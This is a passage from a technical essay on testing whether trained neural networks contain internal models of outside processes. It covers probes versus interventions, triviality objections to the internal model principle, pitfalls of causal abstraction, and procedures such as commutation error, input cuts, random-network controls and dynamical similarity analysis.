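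Their tests concern how states are arranged, and the copying and generator networks pass them equally easily. Each network's state is just (c, p), so the signal's state explains all of its variance. The same linear probe also works when the signal changes to 3, 3, 0, −3, −3, 0. Limiting the reader shows how accessible a variable is but not what keeps it up to date.

### Changing what the probe reads

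A probe may find a variable that the network never uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many equally accurate probes can pick out different directions in the activations, and that accuracy doesn't show which of them, if any, the network uses. The ring with the sign flip, which generates the six-step signal from three units, is a small example. While it follows the signal, its first unit always equals its second minus its third, so a probe can read the current value with perfect accuracy from either the first unit or that difference. But if the output is the first unit, only changing that unit affects the present output.

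To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. They split the activations into separate features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by their importance to the model. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed it in 6%, and removing random ones changed it in 1%.

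The gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses can also vary by layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the model Chameleon-7B had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but the effect of interventions was concentrated in particular layers and largest at layer 5. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) found closer agreement between probes and interventions in two networks trained to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the game state almost as well as nonlinear ones, and interventions confirmed that the networks used what the probes had found.

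Interventions can separate the generator and copying networks, but only if the analyst tracks the effects for long enough. Suppose both networks are at (2, 1), and the analyst changes their states to (−2, −1). Both now predict −1 instead of 1, so by the usual standard the stored values have a causal effect in each. The next two inputs are 1 and −1. The copying network moves to (1, −2) and then to (−1, 1), where it would have been without the change. The generator network moves to (−1, −2) and then to (1, −1), and stays half a cycle away from the signal. An effect on the next output shows that the network uses a variable, and if that effect continues to evolve by the exosystem's rule, the network's own update carries the variable forward.

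### What probes do better

Probes are easy to apply because they need only recorded activations and labels, and they work even where there is no known update rule to compare the network against. For example, a reader can judge whether the writer of a product review is pleased, but nobody has an equation for how the writer's mood changes from one character to the next. The structural condition is of little use here, but a probe and an intervention can still show that the network represents the mood and uses it.

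Probes also help analysts choose which part of a network's state to test structurally. A linear probe that reads c and p gives an analyst two directions to examine, who can then check whether the two readings determine their own next values and whether they keep following the signal without input. In Chameleon-7B, a probe limited to a single direction narrowed the search to layers 0 to 15 but couldn't single out layer 5. Tiwari and colleagues likewise recovered substantially more of the features that affect behavior when they combined the probe's weights with statistics on the features' activations.

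Mutual information can rule out a candidate model. If a memory has only 1.92 bits of information about a signal's phase, and the phase has 2.58 bits, the memory can't be a complete copy that stays in step with the signal, whatever its update rule. A failed linear probe is less conclusive, because the network may encode the variable nonlinearly. As Kutluozen and colleagues note, a linear probe can even miss variables that a network represents linearly, if the network packs more of them into its activations than it has dimensions.

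## Which systems pass the test without seeming to contain a model?

The definition of an internal model requires a map under which the controller's state follows the exosystem's rule. Such maps are easy to find, especially when the analyst can group the controller's states freely, so some systems pass the test even though hardly anyone would call them models.

Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the principle defines a model too weakly to support the psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who cite it as proof that brains and robots need models. The objection applies most easily to Conant and Ashby's version. Suppose the ground around a golf hole slopes so that the ball always rolls in, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. It regulates perfectly, and its action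 is trivially a function of the hole's position, so by their definition it models the hole. Wonham's theorem excludes this case because a constant state can't distinguish one exosystem state from another.

### A bicycle suspension

Thobani offers a bicycle with a suspension spring as a counterexample to Wonham's stricter criteria. The exosystem is the terrain under the front wheel, the plant is the frame and the controller is the spring. The terrain's state is its height and the coming change in height. The change halves at each step until it is below 0.1, and is zero after that. If the height starts at 0 and the first change is 0.4, the heights are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.75 forever. Regulation counts as perfect whenever the terrain is level.

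The controller's state is the spring's length and the change in that length. Thobani assumes that each terrain height compresses the spring by a different amount, which makes the map from terrain to spring injective. Since the terrain follows a rule, the spring's states follow a matching rule. The error signal is the change in the force on the spring. On level ground the error is zero and the spring keeps its length, as error feedback requires.

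Thobani gives two reasons why the spring is still not a model. The match between the spring and the terrain doesn't guide the bicycle's behavior, because it is only a by-product of the terrain pushing on the spring. And no one could run the spring offline to predict the upcoming terrain, because all its information comes from the terrain at that moment.

The physics of the example is doubtful. A real spring carries the same load on every level stretch, high or low, so it settles at the same length. A thermometer would avoid this problem, since its column has a different height at each temperature. Wonham's theorem also requires every steady state to lie in the target set, which excludes terrain that is still rising. Strictly, then, the theorem applies only to level ground, where the only rule the spring and terrain share is that they stay constant, which is also the only rule a cruise controller's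 integrator shares with the road.

An integrator's own update preserves its total when the error is zero, whereas a spring stays compressed only because the ground is still pressing on it. If a rider lifts the wheel, the spring returns to its rest length. The input-cut test therefore shows that the spring, like the copying network, depends on its input, but only if the analyst removes the force. Holding the *change* in force at zero leaves the spring compressed. An analyst therefore has to cut every outside influence on a system, not just the one labeled "error".

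### A rock on a beach

One could amend the principle so that the exosystem must not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle would then have to check this condition in their own cases, and that even the amended version admits the wrong systems. The argument uses any system with both a clock, which is in a different state at every moment, and a mark that records the exosystem's initial state and never changes afterwards.

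Thobani's example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves, while a low first wave drags it down to the seabed, where it stays. The rock's location is the mark, and its radioactive decay is the clock. After the first wave, the sea affects neither the rock's location nor its decay.

| Time on the rock's clock | Wave if the rock is on the beach | Wave if the rock is on the seabed |
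|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | low |
| 1 | low | high |
| 2 | high | low |
| 3 | low | high |

The rock's state consists of a time and a location and never repeats, so it doesn't alternate as the waves do. Thobani gets an alternating pattern by grouping all the rock states that occur with the same wave. The "high" group contains (0, beach), (1, seabed), (2, beach) and so on, and the "low" group contains the rest. Each tick of the clock takes every state in one group to a state in the other. The groups therefore follow the waves' rule without any input, and the map from waves to groups is injective. The same construction works for any exosystem with an update rule, because the mark gives its initial state and the clock gives the number of updates since.

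*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of conscious machines, recounts Hilary Putnam's argument that one can almost always map a physical system's states onto those of any finite-state machine, so that every rock implements every such machine. Requiring a real implementation to also behave correctly under conditions that didn't occur doesn't solve the problem if a state can be defined as "this or that or that" without limit, because one can then find a mapping that covers those conditions too.

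### Does the rock need an infinite list?

Thobani considers whether a person could use the rock to predict the waves. The person would have to know which group the rock's state is in without looking at the sea. The most obvious way is to look up the state in a list, but the clock has infinitely many states, so nobody could store the list. Thobani concludes that the rock is useless as a model unless the states in a group have something else in common.

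This reply doesn't work for the rock itself. The rock is in the "high" group if it is on the beach at an even time or on the seabed at an odd time. Anyone who can convert its radioactivity into elapsed time can apply that rule without a list.

The reply is also weak for clocks with finitely many states. Suppose a repeating clock has 12 positions, and a mark records which of the six phases of the signal 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1 came first. The 72 combinations of position and mark fall into six groups of 12, so the whole list fits on a page. A clock with 10 positions returns to the same position when the signal is four phases further on in its cycle, so the analyst has to merge phases that are four steps apart. That leaves two groups, which show only whether the signal is at an odd or an even place in its cycle. The number of groups is the greatest common divisor of 6 and the number of clock positions,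 so a clock with seven positions gives only the trivial one-state model. A repeating clock must therefore have a suitable period. This restriction doesn't apply to a clock that doesn't repeat during the run, and for a run of 1,000 steps the list has at most 6,000 entries.

A trained transformer's cache keeps a record of the first tokens, and many transformers also receive each token's position. If a signal follows a fixed rule, its first few values and the current position determine its current value. The cache's possible contents can therefore be grouped so that each group matches one value of the signal, even if the transformer has learned nothing about the signal.

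A better objection to the rock is that the exosystem's rule is in the grouping, not the rock. To assign a combination of time and mark to a group, one must start from the exosystem state that the mark indicates and apply the exosystem's update once per tick. For alternating waves, this only requires checking whether a number is even. For a complicated exosystem, the whole simulation would have to happen in the grouping. If an engineer built a device that did this calculation and used the result to move a breakwater, the clock, the mark and the device together would make a reasonable internal model.

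### Two unconnected clocks

By Wonham's criteria, two accurate clocks in different cities model each other, without any regrouping. Each position of one clock's hands corresponds to one position of the other's, and each clock runs by its own rule. But the clocks match only because someone once set them to the same time. If someone moves the hands of one forward by an hour, the other carries on as before.

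Wonham's abstract theorem allows such systems because the total system's update can be any function that meets the assumptions, including one in which the exosystem and the controller have no effect on each other. The theorem doesn't require the controller to act on the plant either. The rule it derives also covers only the target set, so it doesn't describe how the controller reaches that set from outside, which may well be when it most needs a model.

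Like the clocks, the generator network stays out of step if the signal ever skips. The small controller for the six-step signal corrects itself, because a skip makes its error nonzero. A system with feedback in the ordinary sense thus runs independently while its error is zero and responds when it isn't. The conclusion about a copied rule depends only on the independent running. It is debatable whether a model must also respond to the outside world. A printed tide table doesn't, and people still use it to predict the tides.

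### What remains once the map is injective

The proof of Wonham's theorem can be shortened until little of it is left. Suppose that γ, the map from total states to controller states, is injective on the steady states. Each controller state c then comes from a single steady state, γ⁻¹(c), and the controller's rule becomes

β(c) = γ(α(γ⁻¹(c))).

Exactly one rule fits, whatever the system does. Naming the six phases of the signal after six colors is enough to pass the test, and the sequence of colors then "models" the signal.

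Wonham derives injectivity, meaning that no two steady states share a controller state, from error feedback and detectability. On the steady states, the converse also holds, because injectivity ensures that the controller's present state determines its next one and that an observer can tell the steady states apart. The abstract theorem therefore shows little more than that a faithful relabeling of a system has the same dynamics as the system. It makes more sense as a definition of an internal model, but it doesn't establish when real systems satisfy that definition.

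Error feedback constrains more than the steady states, because it applies to the whole target set. Several total states in that set can share a controller state, as in the six-step example, yet each controller state has only one successor. This is a fact about how the controller is wired, and one can't deduce it by relabeling the six steady states. But the copying network satisfies this condition too, so it isn't enough to identify a model.

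### A filter that suits almost any signal

Control theorists have proved a version of the triviality worry themselves, as a useful design method. Marconi, Praly and Isidori, in *Output Stabilization via Nonlinear Luenberger Observers*, consider a linear filter whose state η changes at the rate

Fη + Gu,

where u is the control input that holds the error at zero. F is stable, meaning that the filter's state would fade away without input. Suppose that the process generating u has n state variables. The filter has 2n + 2, in pairs that correspond to n + 1 complex eigenvalues. A designer may choose these almost arbitrarily, as long as the filter fades fast enough and the eigenvalues avoid a set so small that a random choice would almost certainly miss it.

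Once it has settled, the filter's state is a weighted record of the past input, in which older values count for less. Let τ(w) be the record that goes with state w of the generating process. Marconi and colleagues prove that if two states leave the same record, they also require the same control input at that moment. It follows that some continuous function γ recovers the required input from the record:

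γ(τ(w)) = u(w).

If γ(η) replaces u as the filter's input, the filter generates the signal by itself, and τ is an immersion of the outside process in it. Marconi and colleagues point out that earlier designs relied on the assumption that a system with special properties could generate the required input, and that this one does not. As with any immersion, the record may discard part of the process's state.

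A single unit is enough to show the effect in discrete steps. Suppose a unit keeps a third of its old value and adds 7/3 of the current value of the six-step signal. As the signal goes through 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, the unit settles into

1, 5, 4, −1, −5, −4.

These six values are all different, so some curve maps 1 to 2, 5 to 1, 4 to −1 and so on, which recovers the signal. The six values would also differ from each other if the unit kept any other fraction between −1 and 1, except 0 or one half. The choice of weights hardly matters because everything specific to the signal is in the curve. If the input stops, the unit's value shrinks to a third at every step, but if the curve's output becomes the unit's input, the unit continues the cycle on its own.

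Engineers have difficulty finding γ. Bin and colleagues note that it is "only known to exist", and describe methods that approximate it or estimate it from data as the controller runs. It may also be extremely steep in places, because the theorem guarantees only that it is continuous. But anyone who builds such a controller has to build γ into it, so the finished device contains the rule that generates the signal. When an analyst instead finds a stable filter inside a trained network and fits γ afterwards, the analyst has supplied γ. The question is therefore whether the trained network itself computes γ and feeds the result back.

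### Networks with random weights

Similar theorems cover reservoir computing, in which engineers fix a recurrent network's weights at random values and train only a readout. In *Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers*, Hart (2025) studies a network that receives one measured quantity from an outside system with q variables. The network's state must have more than 2q variables and must eventually become a function of the outside system's state. Under some technical conditions on the outside system's repeating cycles, this function is an embedding for almost any network and almost any measured quantity. An embedding is a smooth map that loses no information, so the outside system's complete state can be recovered from the network's state. Hart concludes that a network with randomly drawn weights will almost surely have this property.

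*Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems* (2021) had already proved a result of this kind for random linear networks. *Data-driven cold starting of good reservoirs* (2024) shows that a longer version of the copying network is a special case, by writing a row of 2q + 1 stored inputs as a linear network that shifts each value by one place.

Hart also proves that some of these networks preserve lengths and angles, so the network's activity has exactly the same shape as the outside system's. In the linear case, networks with many different sets of eigenvalues can do this, so even a perfect match in shape leaves the network's own update largely undetermined.

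A commuting diagram on recorded runs is weak evidence of learning. A large enough network that receives a signal will usually produce one before any training, if its state eventually stops depending on where it started. An analyst can at least repeat the test on the same network with random weights and count only the difference between the two results as evidence of learning.

### Any algorithm in any network

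Causal abstraction, a framework for comparing networks with algorithms, relies on interventions, which might seem to rule out accidental matches. An analyst runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would after the corresponding variable was swapped. Since a network may spread a variable over many units, the analyst first applies an invertible alignment map to the activations, makes the swap in the new coordinates, and then converts back.

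Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. Their theorem makes four further assumptions:

- one could list the possible inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
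- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.

The second and third assumptions explain how a network can match an algorithm it does not resemble at all. Because every input produces distinct activations, the map can use them to identify the input. It can then convert each combination of identified inputs into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Most of the algorithm is then in the map, just as the waves' rule was in the grouping of the rock's states.

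The effect also occurs in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and then says that one gives something to the other, and the network must name the recipient. With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues got a perfect match between an algorithm for this task and language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. On a simpler task, which asks whether the items are equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both, a random network matched on over 80% of the swaps. Linear maps were more discriminating. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the linear match improved roughly as the model learned the names task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

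Two results limit this problem. First, the nonlinear map performed poorly on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared while the researchers were fitting it. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires complete information about the network and its activations. Second, on the equality task, no map did better than about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first item, although they suspect that a larger map would have succeeded.

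The theorem is about algorithms that turn an input into an output, so it doesn't prove that every network satisfies the homomorphism condition for every exosystem. It does show that interventions don't protect against an analyst who is free to choose any map. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that many had presumed causal and counterfactual requirements would defeat arguments like Putnam's. They define implementing a computation only relative to a chosen class of maps, and treat the choice of class as a substantial question.

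### Limiting the maps in advance

The simplest fix is to allow only linear maps, or some other small class the analyst chooses before looking at the network. This rules out long lists and most of the curves a generic filter needs. It doesn't rule out the unconnected clocks or a linear driven filter whose signal can be recovered linearly.

A test restricted to linear maps will miss internal models that are really there. The biochemical circuit described earlier has an integrator that appears only after one takes a logarithm. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in layers that no linear map can separate. A vector's direction indicates the symbol, and its order of magnitude indicates the symbol's place in the sequence. But they also report that a rotation was enough to find the expected algorithm in a network trained on the equality task, and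 that as of 2025 nobody had found a nonlinear variable of this kind in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps too, but admit that they can't justify the preference formally. They advise analysts to decide case by case, and to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity if they have no reason to expect linear encoding.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose someone adds a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. An analyst can still choose a direction halfway between this unit and the direction that controls the verb. Say the inert unit is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the verb's coordinate is −1 for "is" and positive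 for "are". If the analyst takes a sentence about a man and replaces its component along the halfway direction with the one from a sentence about a woman, both coordinates rise by 3. The verb's coordinate becomes 2, and "is" changes to "are". The intervention suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, but it doesn't.

The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. They found examples in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that behaving correctly under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

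### Identifying the states without looking outside

Thobani requires an independent way to recognize the rock's groups, which suggests another way to fix the test. The analyst chooses the grouping, or the readout, using some runs and then tests it unchanged on new ones. The nonlinear maps failed this check when the names changed. The check also rules out any list of states that never recur, because an entry for step 500 doesn't apply to step 501.

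Fixing the grouping in advance also makes it possible for the supposed model to be wrong. Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria for saying that part of a system represents something: it carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and it could misrepresent the thing. If the analyst groups the rock's states by the waves that accompany them, the rock can never misrepresent the sea, because the current wave determines which group its state belongs to. Under a fixed rule about even and odd times, the rock would misrepresent the sea the first time an expected wave didn't come.

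But the rock passes this repaired test as long as the waves stay regular, since the short rule works for all future waves. A stricter version would derive the groups from the system alone, for example by merging states that always lead to the same later outputs. The rock has no outputs, so all its states would merge into one and the apparent model would vanish. The drawback for a network is that the groups would reflect whatever distinctions matter to its outputs, and these may not correspond to any outside process that a researcher can name.

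### Interventions on both sides

Changing the controller's state is not enough to exclude the rock, because a rock carried from the beach to the seabed moves to the other group and keeps alternating correctly from there. Changing the outside world or cutting the controller off from it is more informative. The table applies both of these checks and also shows whether success at some task depends on the system's state. It includes the six-step controller for comparison.

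| System | Keeps following the rule when cut off | Catches up if the outside signal jumps | Success at a task depends on its state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle spring | no | yes | yes, arguably |
| Rock on the beach | yes | no | no |
| Either of two unconnected clocks | yes | no | no |
| Generic filter with a readout fitted by the analyst | no | yes | not through that readout |
| Controller for the six-step signal | yes | yes | yes |

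The first two checks have opposite requirements, so together they exclude many systems. A system that only receives the signal fails when it is cut off, while one that matches the signal by coincidence fails when the signal jumps. A controller with error feedback can pass both because the outside world affects it only when there is an error. For the controller, being cut off means that its error input stays at zero.

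These checks require changing the outside process, or at least feeding the network a signal that departs from it. They may also put the network into states that never arise in normal use, where its behavior is weak evidence of what it usually does. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two systems respond identically to corresponding interventions, this does not show where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables requires a further condition, which assigns a separate block of the network to each one.

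### Requiring that the network use the model

Thobani thinks the definition mainly lacks a condition about use. A genuine model makes predictions about variables in the outside system, and an agent must be able to use these predictions to guide its behavior. The map between model and world must then help explain why the agent succeeds at something. Nothing uses the rock's groups or the inert unit's record of gender, so both fail this condition.

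The spring is a harder case than Thobani allows. Its length determines the force on the frame, so changing the length would change how smoothly the bicycle rides. The bicycle therefore uses the spring's state in a causal sense. Thobani would answer that it doesn't use the state as a prediction, but then the condition depends on what counts as a prediction. The offline test gives a clearer reason to exclude the spring. Thobani treats the ability to run offline as a possible extra requirement, but considers complete independence from the world too strict, since even a good controller receives an error signal when it goes off course.

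Under a condition about use, whether a system is a model also depends partly on who is using it. Thobani accepts this consequence. Some cognitive scientists, known as enactivists, would reject the underlying view that models are representations, and instead locate the model in an organism's whole pattern of activity, including its actions. For trained networks, the practical difficulty is choosing the tasks. A network could contain an exact, self-running copy of an outside process, but if the copy had no effect on any task the researchers tried, it would not count as a model under the condition until someone found a task that depended on it.

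## How would one run the test on a network, and how close must the match be?

There is no established standard for testing whether a trained network contains an internal model. One can, however, assemble a procedure from control theory, neuroscience, research on networks' internal workings, and system identification, which fits dynamical models to recordings:

1. Name the outside system.
2. Choose network variables that are closed under the update.
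3. Fix the class of maps.
4. Fit a map on some runs and measure its error on others.
5. Cut the input.
6. Shift the mapped state and follow the effect.
7. Repeat the measurements on controls.

### Choosing what to compare

To name the outside system, the analyst writes down its state, its update and the length of its time step before looking at the network. A common mistake is to leave something out of the state. An analyst who takes only the latest value of the six-step signal as its state can detect the mistake from the signal alone, because the same value can be followed by different values. The time step can also be wrong. If a network updates twice for each new value, its state might turn by 30 degrees at each update, and would match the signal's 60 degrees only if the analyst compared every second state.

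To check closure, the analyst predicts the next value of the chosen variables from their present values and the input, then repeats the prediction with the rest of the network's state added. If the added state improves the prediction on new runs, the variables are not closed. But this test can miss a failure of closure if it uses only recorded runs. The ring of three units sends (a, b, d) to (b, d, −a), and while it follows the signal, d always equals b − a. The pair (a, b) therefore seems to determine its own next value, although the new b comes from d. The failure appears when the analyst changes d without changing a or b.

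The analyst has to choose the class of maps in advance because a flexible enough map can itself supply the outside system's rule. If the class is too wide, the match is nearly perfect on the fitted runs but worse on new ones, and it is often just as good for a network with random weights. A class that is too narrow gives a poor match everywhere, even if the network's output continues the signal correctly when it runs alone.

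### Measuring the commutation error

The commutation error is the gap between the two routes around the commuting diagram. Let s be the outside system's update, F the network's update and T the fitted map. On runs that played no part in the fitting, the analyst computes

average size of T(s(w)) − F(T(w)), divided by the average size of T(w).

Without the division, a map that sent everything close to zero would score very well. If the outside process is random, the two routes give probability distributions instead of single states. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which defines such maps between decision problems, compares the distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.

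The new runs must include states that the earlier runs did not. The six-step signal visits only six states, so the later part of a run just repeats the earlier part. A better test uses another signal that follows the same rule, such as 3, 3, 0, −3, −3, 0. If the signal changes slowly, the network's error must also be well below the error of guessing that nothing changes. For a signal that turned by only 1 degree per step, that guess would explain 99.97% of the variance in the next state.

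### Cutting the input and shifting the state

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) points out that for any recurrent network, some feedforward network behaves the same way. Claims about internal dynamics therefore need a direct test, and the input-cut test is the most direct. If the network receives an error, the analyst holds that error at zero. If it receives the signal, the analyst can remove the signal or replace it with unrelated input of the same kind. Feeding the network's own prediction back to it is a weaker test, because that feedback turns even the copying network into a generator.

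A network that only stores its input, like the copying network, stops following the signal once the input is cut off and the stored values run out. A failure to follow the signal is harder to interpret if the network always had input during training, because the cut may push its state outside its normal range. The analyst can detect this by comparing the states after the cut with that range.

Next, the analyst sets the network's state to the one T assigns to a different phase of the signal and checks that later outputs follow the signal from that phase. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) states the general requirement that the diagram also commute under interventions. This means that changing the network and then mapping must give the same result as mapping first and then making the corresponding change in the simpler model.

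The shift should take place while the input is cut. With its error input connected, the small controller for the six-step signal corrects a shift within two steps, and the copying network overwrites its memory just as quickly. With the error held at zero, the controller keeps the new phase. If the output changes once and then returns to its old course, the network uses the variable but doesn't carry it forward. If the output never changes, the network probably doesn't use the variable. Huang and colleagues suggest a similar check for models of brain circuits, which is to apply the same known disturbance to the model and the circuit and compare their responses.

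### Controls

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same design shows how much of a result comes from the architecture. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies a recurrent image classifier whose state moves toward fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. Near these points, the largest eigenvalue of the update had a median magnitude of 0.15, so small deviations died away quickly. But the median was 0.05 in an untrained version, so the attraction did not come from training.

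One untrained network is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the comparison as a statistical test, with the p-value

(1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomized networks).

With five randomized networks, the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

Testing the network against a wrong exosystem is a stricter control. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts in networks trained to solve differential equations. Its comparison group includes untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and a result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of that group. The paper rejects the simpler control of shuffling a concept's values across positions because shuffling destroys smoothness, so every smooth concept passed easily. For the six-step signal, a reasonable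 wrong exosystem would be an equally regular signal that repeats every five steps. If the network appears to model both signals equally well, the match probably comes from the map rather than the network.

The last control replaces the network's state with a list of the latest raw inputs. If the commutation error stays the same, it is not evidence that the network contributes anything. The copying network fails this control by construction.

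### How small errors grow

No trained network will match an outside system exactly, and a network that predicts one step accurately can still be far off many steps later. In suitable coordinates, the six states of the example signal lie on a circle, and each update turns them by 60 degrees. If a network's update turns them by 61 degrees instead, its prediction of the next state is off by only 1.7% of the signal's amplitude, which gives an R² of about 0.9997. But when the network runs without input, the error grows by one degree per step, and after 180 steps the network is 180 degrees out of phase with the signal. Changing one weight in the generator network from 1 to about 0.97 is enough to cause this.

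Now suppose a network turns by the correct 60 degrees but has eigenvalues of size 0.99, so it loses 1% of its amplitude at each step. Its one-step R² is even higher, at 0.9999, but only about 37% of the amplitude remains after 100 steps. The table gives each network's distance from the signal, as a share of the signal's amplitude.

| Steps without input | Distance, turning by 61 degrees | Distance, losing 1% per step |
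|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| 180 | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| 360 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The 61-degree network is back in phase with the signal after 360 steps, because it has completed 61 cycles while the signal has completed 60. An analyst who checked only at that step would find a perfect match.

A general bound follows from two numbers. Let ε be the largest one-step commutation error, and let L be the largest factor by which the network's update can stretch the gap between two states. At each step, the update multiplies the existing gap by at most L, and the mismatch between the rules adds at most ε. After n steps, the distance is therefore at most

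ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If L is 1, this equals nε, so the error grows at most in proportion to time. For the 61-degree network, the bound at 60 steps is 1.05, and the actual distance is 1.00. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. With L at 1.1, a one-step error of 0.001 can reach about 1.2 after 50 steps. If L is below 1, the distance never exceeds ε/(1 − L), but this limit can still be large. For the network that loses 1% per step, the limit is 0.01/0.01 = 1, the signal's whole amplitude, and the distance approaches it as the network's state fades to zero.

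The bound is often too loose because L depends on the coordinates. When the generator network stores the current and previous values, its update can stretch a gap by a factor of 1.62 in one step, although no gap keeps growing. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* reports the same mismatch in its image classifier, where every eigenvalue was below 1 at the fixed points but the one-step stretch was above 1. Running the network and measuring the distance directly is usually better.

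How close the match must be therefore depends on how long it has to last. To stay within 10 degrees of the signal for 1,000 steps, a network without input must get the rotation per step right to within 0.01 degrees, which corresponds to a one-step R² of about 0.99999997. Differences this small are too hard to judge from R², so an analyst should instead report the angle and size of the relevant eigenvalues, or the number of steps before the distance exceeds a stated limit. If the outside system is chaotic, tiny errors grow exponentially and no realistic match between trajectories lasts long, so the comparison has to use other properties of the two systems.

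### Linearizing around fixed points

One such property is the set of fixed points. A procedure by Sussillo and Barak, which *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) summarizes, searches for states h that make

½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

as small as possible for a given input x. At each such state, the analyst computes the Jacobian, the matrix that best approximates the update nearby, and its eigenvalues show whether small deviations grow, fade or rotate. Networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, which makes the arrangement useful for comparison.

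A network can have a fixed point in the right place but behave differently around it from the system it models. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) compares trained recurrent networks with the chaotic systems they learned to imitate. For one system, Dadras, about 12–14% of the networks' fixed points that matched in position had extra directions in which deviations grew.

Linearization is also unreliable for the kind of signal used here. It reliably describes the qualitative behavior near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue has size 1, a condition that *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) takes from the Hartman–Grobman theorem. The six-step signal has two eigenvalues, both of size 1. Suppose a network rotates its state by 60 degrees at each step and also multiplies the amplitude r by 1 − r²/100. Its Jacobian at zero matches the signal's, but a cycle that starts with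 amplitude 1 shrinks by about 42% over 100 steps.

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, criticize the common practice of including "slow points", where the state barely changes. Analysts choose the threshold for "slow" subjectively, and linear approximations are not valid around such points. Even around a true fixed point, a linear approximation can't cover a region that contains several fixed points or a repeating cycle. Their method instead fits nonlinear equations on a low-dimensional surface that attracts nearby states. In a 100-unit network that generates a sine wave, the linearization at the fixed point predicts an oscillation that keeps growing. The two-dimensional surface extends beyond the region where that linearization holds and contains the network's actual oscillation.

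### Fitting a linear update to recordings

Koopman's approach avoids linearization at a point by changing what the analyst measures. If a positive number is squared at every step, its update is nonlinear, but its logarithm simply doubles. The Koopman operator describes how all possible measurements of a system evolve, and it is linear even when the system is not. It usually involves infinitely many measurements, so in practice analysts choose a finite list, often including past values, and find the matrix A that best predicts the next measurements from the present ones. This is dynamic mode decomposition. A version for systems with inputs, described in *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023), fits

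next x ≈ Ax + Bu,

where u is the input.

On ordinary runs, the copying network and the generator network go through the same states, so the fit can't distinguish them, with or without the input term. Small random disturbances of the input help, because the copying network stores them and the generator network ignores them. Huang and colleagues note more generally that the fit will miss some of a network's patterns if the input doesn't vary enough. When the true input is unknown, a substitute may be adequate. In one of their tests, they replaced the input with random numbers, and the estimated differences between networks' own dynamics still correlated strongly with the correct ones.

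The analyst must also choose how many patterns to keep. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, warn that keeping too many adds spurious ones and keeping too few loses information. They choose the number automatically by estimating which patterns are stronger than noise would produce. When they spread the three variables of the Lorenz system over 128 measurements, their rule recovered the number three under moderate noise.

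### Comparing two systems directly

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), a method by Ostrow and colleagues, compares two systems' fitted updates after a rotation or reflection. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that close alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for two systems to be the same up to relabeling.

A close match under rotation isn't necessary, because many valid relabelings are not rotations. The two-unit networks with weights 1, −1, 1, 0 and 2, −3, 1, −1 generate the same signal, and a simple change of variables converts one into the other. But no rotation or reflection brings their weight matrices closer than 2.3, measured by the root of the summed squared differences. The method's usual processing rescales the recordings, which would remove this difference but not those caused by nonlinear relabelings.

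Alignment isn't sufficient because two different systems can have Koopman operators that align perfectly. Godara and colleagues give the example of two systems that shift infinite sequences, one built from two symbols and the other from three. Each system also has a two-position switch that never moves. The number of states that return to themselves after n steps is 2 × 2ⁿ in the first system and 2 × 3ⁿ in the second, so no relabeling of states can make the systems match.

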